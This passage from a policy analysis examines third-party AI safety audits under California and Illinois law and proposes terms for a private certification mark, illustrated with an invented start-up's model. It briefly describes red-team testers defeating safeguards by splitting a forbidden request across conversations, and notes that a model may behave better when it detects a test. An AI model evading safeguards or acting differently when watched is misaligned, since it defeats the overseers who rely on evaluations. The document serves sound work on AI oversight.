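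Starting one year after its designation, an IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature. Each report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and discloses any changes to its application details, as well as any changes in governance or funding that could affect its independence. An IVO may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years.

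An IVO's reports don't have to include how many models it assessed, how many did badly, or how often a later test contradicted its findings. Energy Star publishes some figures of this kind, and they showed the high failure rate among light bulbs and fittings. Without such figures, legislators could read an IVO's reports for years and not notice that it had never found a serious fault.

### Competitors in the working groups

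The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help it identify standards and write its criteria. Including company engineers partly answers TechNet's complaint that the 2025 bill excluded industry. Engineers who build frontier models also know things about testing them that few outsiders do.

It also gives companies a chance to shape rules that affect their rivals, as M&M did at ASME in the *Hydrolevel* case. Bringing competitors together offers some protection, since OpenAI's engineers would probably notice if Google's proposed a test that favoured Google. But both might accept an expensive requirement that only start-ups would struggle to meet. The law lists start-ups among those the agency should consult "as appropriate", but doesn't guarantee them a place in the groups.

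The groups only advise. The agency decides, and it must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. That report would do more to prevent favouritism if it named who proposed each requirement and their employer.

### What an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. If a patient sues the developer of a medical chatbot over dangerous advice, the developer can point to its audit as evidence that it took care. The patient can reply that the audit did not cover medical advice, or that the developer changed the chatbot afterwards. The judge or jury decides how much the audit matters.

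In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys said courts already did nearly the same thing, so the clause may change little. It does settle that an audit doesn't shield a developer from liability. A developer also cannot be held liable merely for failing to meet one of the standards.

The clause refers to any completed audit, whether or not the product did well. An audit could therefore help the patient too. If the auditor warned that the chatbot gave dangerous doses and the developer ignored the warning, the report would be strong evidence of negligence. That gives developers a reason to fix the faults an auditor finds, but also a reason to choose an auditor who writes vague reports or to avoid an audit altogether.

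SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

### AB 1405: a register of auditors

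AB 1405 has a wider reach. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. For example, California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether they follow it would be covered. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon probably would not be covered, unless a state law made it necessary.

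Auditors can register without passing an examination. They submit their business details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a registration number, which auditors must display in their advertising. The agency must also state publicly that registration is not an endorsement, though customers who see an official number in an advertisement may still mistake it for an endorsement.

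Each audit report must describe the auditor's findings, possible remedies, and any gaps in the evidence or access. METR reported similar gaps in its inquiry at OpenAI. The auditor must keep the supporting records for ten years. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so a hospital considering the product would have to ask for it.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

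The conflict rules forbid an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie. Auditors also may not judge their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the client. A certifier that helps vendors fix their controls before assessing them, as AIUC does, could violate this rule if its work were a covered audit.

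Accountants can satisfy these rules by following those of their own profession. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. Accounting firms will therefore have less new compliance work than specialist AI laboratories, although the accounting profession's existing rules are also demanding.

### The lost year between auditor and employer

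Legislators weakened the rule on auditors moving between jobs. The original bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). An amendment added a ban on auditing anyone who had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months.

The signed law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so an engineer can apply to the developer the day after finishing one. The rule for former employees still covers the previous 12 months, but only for people who had a significant role in whatever the auditor is now examining. Someone who left a developer's sales team in May could help audit its biosecurity safeguards in June.

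The shorter ban would make auditors easier to recruit, since few people can evaluate frontier models and some would refuse the job if it closed off the best-paid work for a year. But an engineer who hopes to join OpenAI next month has much the same reason to please it as one already negotiating. Another firm's back-checks might catch a false report but would not remove the incentive to write one.

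A private certifier could try to restore the longer ban in its contracts. But California generally voids contracts that stop people from working in their profession, and the original bill had to override that law expressly. A certifier may have to settle for disclosure, such as publishing the names of auditors who joined a client within a year.

### Illinois requires the audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires independent audits every year from 2028. It applies to developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any significant deviations, the quality of its internal controls, and any conflicts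 of interest among the audit staff.

Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency can obtain the audit reports, and developers must publish summaries, so buyers will learn more from an Illinois audit than AB 1405 guarantees them. The revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of an audit, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. A developer with a modest framework could comply fully and still release a model that fails another evaluator's tests. The developer also hires its auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient.

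The two states' laws could complement each other. Illinois's law creates demand for auditors in 2028, when California's criteria for IVOs should be ready. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois might choose an IVO designated by California to reassure customers, but Illinois would not have to treat the designation as proof of competence.

Promoters of a Minnesota proposal have presented it as a "gold standard" seal, which is much closer to a certification mark than anything in California's law. That description is risky because buyers would take it to mean that the product was among the safest available, which an evaluator can seldom show. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have a federal centre license IVOs, and would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. TechNet, which also points to proposals in Ohio and Connecticut,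 fears that developers will face conflicting definitions of good practice.

### Do the Californian laws prevent capture?

The laws prevent laxity mainly by increasing what an IVO loses if it is caught. An IVO that grants a false pass could lose its state designation as well as clients. But the hypothetical evaluator from earlier would still gain from a false pass unless losing the designation cost it more than another $10 million. Few IVOs are likely to earn that much from the designation in its early years.

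Raising the chance of being caught would work better, but neither law requires anyone to repeat an IVO's tests. The agency may investigate complaints about registered auditors, but developers will not complain about lenient reports, and few other people will see those reports. An auditor's own employees are the most likely to expose leniency, so whistleblower protection is one of AB 1405's more valuable rules.

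The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about relying on pre-release audits also applies here. SB 813 partly addresses it, since the bill calls for considering whether IVOs can assess systems "in operation". But it does not specify how often IVOs must reassess a system, or whether an update requires a new audit.

The Alliance for Secure AI's answer to such worries was a standing commission to keep the standards up to date, but legislators removed it. The agency must still review its own criteria regularly. However, two IVOs could meet those criteria with tests of very different difficulty, and developers might pick the one with easier tests.

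Audits are less likely to shut out rivals while they are voluntary. The agency must also try to accept companies' existing audits for similar purposes, which should save small firms some money. But a large developer can afford a $500,000 audit that would be useful evidence in a future lawsuit, and many start-ups cannot. If hospitals or insurers began to insist on IVO audits, those start-ups would be at a greater disadvantage. SB 813 does not give developers a right to be assessed, to be given reasons or to appeal an unfair result.

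In 2025 the attorney general was to consider a certifier's independence from the AI industry as a whole, but the signed law emphasises independence from the company under assessment. An IVO that earned most of its income from one large developer could therefore be formally independent of that developer's rival and still gain from judging the rival harshly. The agency could use its general power over conflicts of interest to prevent this, and its criteria ought to mention the problem explicitly.

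### Could an IVO issue its own mark?

An IVO could probably award a seal, since SB 813 does not mention seals or forbid IVOs to award them. An IVO that sold no AI models could also meet the American trademark rules for owning a certification mark. Their ban on discriminatory refusal to certify would then give developers some protection that SB 813 lacks, though the remedy is limited.

An evaluator can already offer a mark without state approval, so it would not need to wait for 2028. Designation as an IVO would mainly help buyers know that somebody had examined its methods and finances. A mark reading "Tested by an IVO designated by California" would be true but might mislead them, because many people would read it as California's approval of the model, which the state expressly disclaims. The IVO would do better to keep the state's name off the mark and explain its designation in the public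 listing.

Owners of certification marks often charge for a licence to display them, but an IVO that did so would arguably break the ban on payments that depend on the result, because only developers whose models pass would need a licence. For example, if an IVO charged $50,000 for an assessment and another $100,000 a year for the mark, two-thirds of its first-year income from that developer would depend on a pass. The IVO could instead charge $150,000 for every assessment and license the mark for free. A separate certifier could also own the mark and collect the licence fees, but it would then have a reason to prefer IVOs that pass more models.

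## Terms for an AI safety mark, tested against the cases

California will vet evaluators but has left others to write the terms of any mark. The White House has settled even less. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs an audit firm that might gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators also signed a letter in September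 supporting standards for independent evaluators.

A private certifier could write such rules into its contracts. The table proposes a set of terms.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Wording | The mark reads "Met threshold Y", gives the month of the test and links to a full statement. The certifier decides which hazards the tests cover |
| Owner | A non-profit owns the mark. It makes no models and sells no advice or insurance. Nobody may join its board or vote on the standard who has worked for, or held a stake in, a developer, evaluator or AI insurer in the past two years |
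| Assignment | A separate fund draws the evaluator by lot. The developer may object to a conflict of interest but may not choose |
| Payment | The fund pays evaluators the same for a pass or a failure. Its money comes from application fees and from the largest developers, which pay three years in advance. Displaying the mark is free |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests in every evaluation |
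| Model changes | The mark covers one set of weights with listed filters, prompts and tools. It ends if the developer changes the weights, loosens a filter or goes beyond the list, and after 12 months in any case |
| Register | A public list shows every award, refusal, lapse and withdrawal, with dates, the evaluator's name and the number of attempts |
| Refusals | The developer gets written reasons within two weeks and may appeal to people who took no part in the decision |
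| New standards | The certifier gives 90 days' notice, with its reasons and the names and employers of those who proposed the change. Emergency changes apply at once but expire after 90 days unless the board confirms them |
| Fees | For each evaluation or retest, a developer pays the full cost or 1% of its annual spending, whichever is lower |

### What the mark says, and who owns it

"Met threshold Y" is the strongest claim an evaluator can honestly support, and the date shows buyers how old the evidence is. The threshold may still be a poor measure of the hazard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The full statement should therefore explain in plain words what the testers did. The wording is also duller marketing than a rival's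 "trusted AI", so developers may not think it worth the trouble.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls for certificates for high-stakes AI to require evidence of benefit as well as the absence of harm. Buyers would like that evidence, but the benefits of a general-purpose model depend on who uses it and for what, so a single claim about them would be vague. The requirement would also favour developers that already have many customers, since a new company has no record of benefits to show.

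The certifier sets the audit's scope because a narrow audit can be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

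The limits on board membership would keep a developer from ruling on a rival's product, as Hydrolevel's competitor did. They would also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, but the board could still invite developers' engineers to give evidence at public meetings. Hospitals and banks should have some seats but not a majority, since a buyer that wants a cheap model may prefer an easy test.

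### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

Several recent proposals would stop developers from hiring their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support it.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, Tech Policy Press, 2025) proposes a common fund run by an independent non-profit. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to between $10 million and $50 million each for the largest. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

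Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want a law that compels companies to pay into a fund. A fund administrator would then select and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any part in the administrator's governance.

Brundage and colleagues list other funding sources in an appendix but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The appendix mostly does not specify who would choose the evaluator, so the table gives the most likely answer.

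| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Developers can stay out, and politicians can put pressure on the clearinghouse |
| Common fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Mainly the largest developers | The fund | Developers can stop paying |
| Compulsory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies that the law covers | The fund's administrator | Nothing happens until legislators act, and companies can lobby to weaken the law |
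| Insurers (Brundage and colleagues) | Insurers, which would probably recover the cost in premiums | Probably the insurer | Insurers have little reason to test for harms they do not cover |
| Regulator's pool (Brundage and colleagues) | Whoever the regulator charges | Probably the regulator | A new government can change the regulator's priorities |
| Business customers (Brundage and colleagues) | Firms in regulated or high-stakes industries | Probably those firms | Each would rather let the others pay, and some want a cheap model to pass |
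| Industry levy (Brundage and colleagues) | Developers | An industry body or an independent one | An industry body may favour its largest members |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since an insurer profits from measuring risk accurately. But AI insurance is still immature. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says insurance is not "a ready-made lever" for spreading assurance and will probably deal mainly with legal liability.

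The clearinghouse would both accredit auditors and assign them, so a developer could not shop around for one. However, the Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. It therefore proposes leaving the testing to private auditors and the oversight to government. A federal clearinghouse that assigned the auditors would still be vulnerable, as the Cyber Trust Mark was when it lost its lead administrator within a year of a change of government.

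A private certifier cannot tax anyone, so its best option is something like Koivula and Tlaie's fund, with safeguards against a developer that stops paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a partial model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, though the board still relies on Meta for further money. If developers paid three years in advance, none could cut off the fund as soon as its model failed. At Koivula and Tlaie's rates, each large developer would have to pay $30 million to $150 million up front, and few would do that unless their customers insisted on the mark.

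### Too few developers and too few evaluators

There are very few large clients and few evaluators. Six AI companies signed the White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. By contrast, the Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms for its 473 factories.

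More money would not solve this quickly. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would fund at most fifty audits at AAL-2, the level at which auditors check a company's records as well as its model. If each audit took eight people four months, fifty audits would occupy about 133 people full-time for a year, not counting back-checks. The certifier could reasonably ask for smaller contributions at first and spend part of them on training auditors.

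Specialisation shrinks the pool of evaluators further. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. If only one qualified evaluator can do the biology tests, a lottery will always pick that one.

Random assignment also does less to keep evaluators honest in a small market. In the earlier model of an evaluator's incentives, it removed the evaluator's penalty for honestly failing a developer, but a developer that fails can leave a voluntary scheme altogether. Suppose six developers each bring $2 million of work a year, three evaluators share the work equally, and an honest failure has a 50% chance of driving a developer away. Each evaluator then expects to lose about $330,000 a year from a failure, compared with $1 million for a single evaluator hired directly by that developer. An evaluator with a small budget would still notice the smaller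 loss.

The fund could reduce it further by paying evaluators a yearly retainer, much as the Orthodox Union pays its rabbis salaries. It could also draw individuals rather than firms by lot. A team of six from a list of 200 people would be much harder for a developer to predict or cultivate than one firm out of five. Kalkar and colleagues would allow groups of evaluators to work together as long as one organisation remains accountable. Such teams would work more slowly at first, and some employers would refuse to lend their best people.

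A lottery can't fix the social closeness between evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the two groups overlap heavily and share professional networks and ideas about risk. The fund could add evaluators from other fields, such as hospital safety or bank security, who know less about AI but have fewer friends in the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This should improve access, but an evaluator who has spent a year among a developer's staff may find it harder to fail that developer's model.

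### Checking a little of every evaluation

Gujarat's back-checks repeated a random 20% of readings. With only ten AI evaluations a year, repeating 20% of them in full would mean checking two. An evaluator that skipped tests in one evaluation would have an 80% chance of not being checked on it.

The certifier would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every evaluation than to repeat every test in a fifth of evaluations. If a careless evaluator makes up the results of five tests out of 20, a second team that repeats four tests at random has about a 72% chance of checking at least one of the invented results. Across ten evaluations, both approaches repeat the same number of tests, but this one requires access to ten developers instead of two. If the evaluator invents only one result, the chance of checking it is still 20%.

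The second team should check failures as well as passes, and the certifier could slip in models with planted faults. Kalkar and colleagues recommend similar blind tests, which forensic laboratories have used to see how examiners perform in routine work. They would make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense and would give no new assignments to serious or repeat offenders. But with five evaluators, suspending one would remove a fifth of the market's capacity, so the certifier might be tempted to overlook bad work.

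### When a change ends the mark

Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. would both limit an evaluator's findings to the system it examined. That rule could discourage developers from fixing their models. A developer that discovers a way around its filters should not have to choose between closing the gap and keeping the mark. The certifier could let a developer that tightens a filter keep the mark for 30 days while evaluators repeat the relevant tests. Some developers would describe other changes as tightening, so the decision has to belong to the certifier, as it belonged to UL in the *ICCS* case.

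Hosted models can also change without a new release. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to compressed or weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. A developer that does this would have to submit the compressed version for testing too. The certifier could look for unlisted changes by querying the live service with software such as stampr-AI, which tries to recognise a model from its answers. Because the software can be wrong, the certifier should confirm a suspected change against the developer's records before withdrawing the mark.

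### The register, refusals and new standards

A public register stops a developer from hiding a failed attempt, but it could discourage careful developers from applying. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain that a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful information to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a company that says little avoids this. A developer that never applied would look better than one that failed once and fixed the problem. The certifier could reduce this disadvantage by publishing a refusal only after any appeal and by showing the later pass next to it. It should still list developers that withdrew after testing began, because otherwise developers with bad early results would withdraw to avoid a published refusal.

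Reasons for refusals matter most when a certifier has discretion. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses certificates for AI agents that act for people on online platforms, proposes that certifiers distinguish documented technical risks from a platform's wish to keep such agents out. An AI safety certifier should likewise record the test result or missing evidence behind every refusal. Kalkar and colleagues add that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a developer cannot get a better result by withholding its logs.

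An appeal must not give unsafe models a second chance to pass by luck. If evaluators wrongly pass 10% of unsafe models and every refused developer gets a fresh test, 19% of unsafe models will pass. The appeal panel should therefore look for mistakes in the first evaluation and keep the evidence that holds up. Kalkar and colleagues would use a protected reserve to pay other evaluators to review disputed findings, and neither the original evaluator nor the companies could veto its use. In a small market, the certifier may have to find those reviewers abroad or at a public institute.

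Advance notice gives small developers time to prepare for a new standard, but the certifier may then spend 90 days awarding marks under a test it knows is weak. It therefore needs to be able to make emergency changes. Some tests may also be too new to standardise. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns, in discussing certificates for the methods that assurance firms use, that certification is static and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The certifier could publish results from experimental tests without making them a condition of the mark.

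The fee depends on spending rather than revenue because a start-up with no sales may have billions of dollars from investors. The largest developers would subsidise everyone else and might resent it. Low fees could attract careless applications, so the fund might subsidise only two attempts per model.

### One mark or several

Having several marks would give both safe and unsafe models more chances to pass. Suppose each certifier wrongly refuses 10% of safe models and wrongly passes 10% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. With three certifiers instead of one, the chance that a safe model gets no mark falls from 10% to 0.1%. The chance that an unsafe model gets at least one rises from 10% to 27%.

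Competition could also make each certifier less careful. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit industry, warns that auditors who don't do the work properly can undercut those who do. Buyers might not notice the difference, judging by the shoppers who recognised a fake privacy seal more often than a real one.

A single mark would spread any flaw in its tests across the whole market, and a developer wrongly refused the mark could not get certified elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is one mark with one public standard and several evaluators. The mark's owner could let other certifiers copy the standard, but not the logo or the secret test questions. A rival could then start more quickly if the owner became lax or hostile. Barnett's warning that easy entry makes certifiers less careful would apply less to a non-profit with fixed funding,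 because it does not rely on future profits.

The mark's owner could not monopolise the market anyway, because AIUC-1 already exists and MLCommons plans its own label. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations, and companies they verify can use the result as evidence in civil cases.

### An invented model goes through the scheme

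Suppose a start-up called Tern spends $6 million a year and has built its first general-purpose model, Tern 1. Tern applies for the mark on 1 March and submits a fingerprint of the model's weights, its filters, and a list of the prompts and tools that customers may use. The certifier first tests Tern 1 with the safeguards off and finds that it can give real help with breaking into computer networks. Tern 1 therefore needs the full set of safeguard tests, which a weaker model could have skipped.

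Five evaluators are qualified. One has no free staff and another recently hired Tern's head of security, so the fund draws from the other three.

The standard requires the safeguards to withstand 200 hours of skilled attack, but the testers get past them after 60 by spreading a forbidden request over several conversations. They also count 12 answers about network security as failures. A second team repeats four of the 20 tests and gets the same results. On 10 May the certifier refuses the mark and explains both findings.

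Tern appeals. It argues that the 12 answers are in ordinary textbooks and that no real attacker would spend 60 hours on its model. The panel accepts the argument about textbooks, and the certifier publishes that interpretation for future applicants. But the panel rejects the argument about attackers because the 200-hour rule applies to everyone, so the refusal stands.

Tern rebuilds its filters and requests a retest. New testers attack for 200 hours without success, the back-check confirms the result, and Tern 1 receives the mark on 1 August. The register shows that it passed on the second attempt.

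| Step | Total cost | Tern pays |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Back-check of the first evaluation | $80,000 | $0 |
| Appeal | $30,000 | $0 |
| Retest | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Back-check of the retest | $30,000 | $0 |
| Total | $690,000 | $120,000 |

In October a company called Harbour fine-tunes Tern 1 on medical notes and advertises the result with Tern's mark. A hospital finds that the file's fingerprint is not in the register and reports it. Harbour removes the mark and applies for its own. The fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, and testers get past its safeguards in 15 hours. The certifier refuses Harbour's application, but Tern keeps its mark because its own model has not changed.

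On 15 January Tern replaces the model with Tern 1.5, which has new weights. The mark ends that day, and the register records a lapse. If Tern had kept displaying the mark, the certifier's routine queries would probably have exposed the change, and the register would have recorded a withdrawal for misuse.

The process took five months, which is not slow by the standards of other industries. The UK government cites a survey in which security certification under the international Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. But Tern 1 carried the mark for only five and a half months, so the scheme spent about $125,000 for each month of certified use. Testing Tern 1.5 before its release would avoid a gap in certification, but the testing would still have to be paid for.

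### The earlier failures under these terms

In the table, "prevented" means that the same conduct would no longer work.

| Earlier failure | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ICCS used UL's mark before UL had approved the product | Less likely | Buyers can check the fingerprint of a file, though not of a hosted model |
| TRUSTe skipped yearly reviews | Prevented | A listing ends after 12 months unless the register shows a new test |
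| Untrustworthy websites were more likely to have TRUSTe's seal | Less likely | Tests reject some bad applicants, and the register shows repeated attempts |
| People thought web seals promised more than they did | Untouched | Many buyers will see the logo and never read the statement |
| Gujarat's auditors reported false readings | Less likely | Developers cannot choose their evaluators, and a second team repeats some tests |
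| Standard and Poor's raised its ratings after issuers began to pay | Less likely | Evaluators earn the same for a failure, but an unhappy developer can leave the scheme |
| PIP showed its certifier one gel and used another | Less likely | Evaluators compare the live model with the one they tested, but a developer can still falsify records |
| PIP went bankrupt and its victims sued the certifier | Untouched | The terms do not provide compensation |
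| A competitor helped to write ASME's answer about Hydrolevel's device | Less likely | Competitors cannot vote on the standard, but an official could still help one in secret |
| Steel companies packed a vote against plastic conduit | Prevented | Nobody can buy a vote by joining |
| The film ratings board gave a major studio more help than an independent producer | Less likely | Every refused developer gets written reasons, but staff could still give private advice |
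| The Swiss watch standard became harder for smaller firms to meet | Less likely | The certifier must give notice and reasons, but it can still adopt a rule that hurts small firms |
| Energy Star certified products that did not exist | Prevented | An evaluator needs a working model to test |
| The Cyber Trust Mark stalled after a change of government | Less likely | The owner does not need a public budget, but officials can still investigate it |
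| OpenAI limited what METR could examine and publish | Less likely | The certifier sets the scope, and a developer that withholds necessary evidence gets no mark |
| AIUC lets vendors decide which agent to submit | Less likely | The certifier decides which hazards to test, but the developer still chooses which model to enter |
| California lets an auditor apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends | Untouched | The two-year rule covers the certifier's board, not the evaluators' staff |
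| A model may behave better when it detects a test | Untouched | A second team that runs the same test can get the same misleading result |
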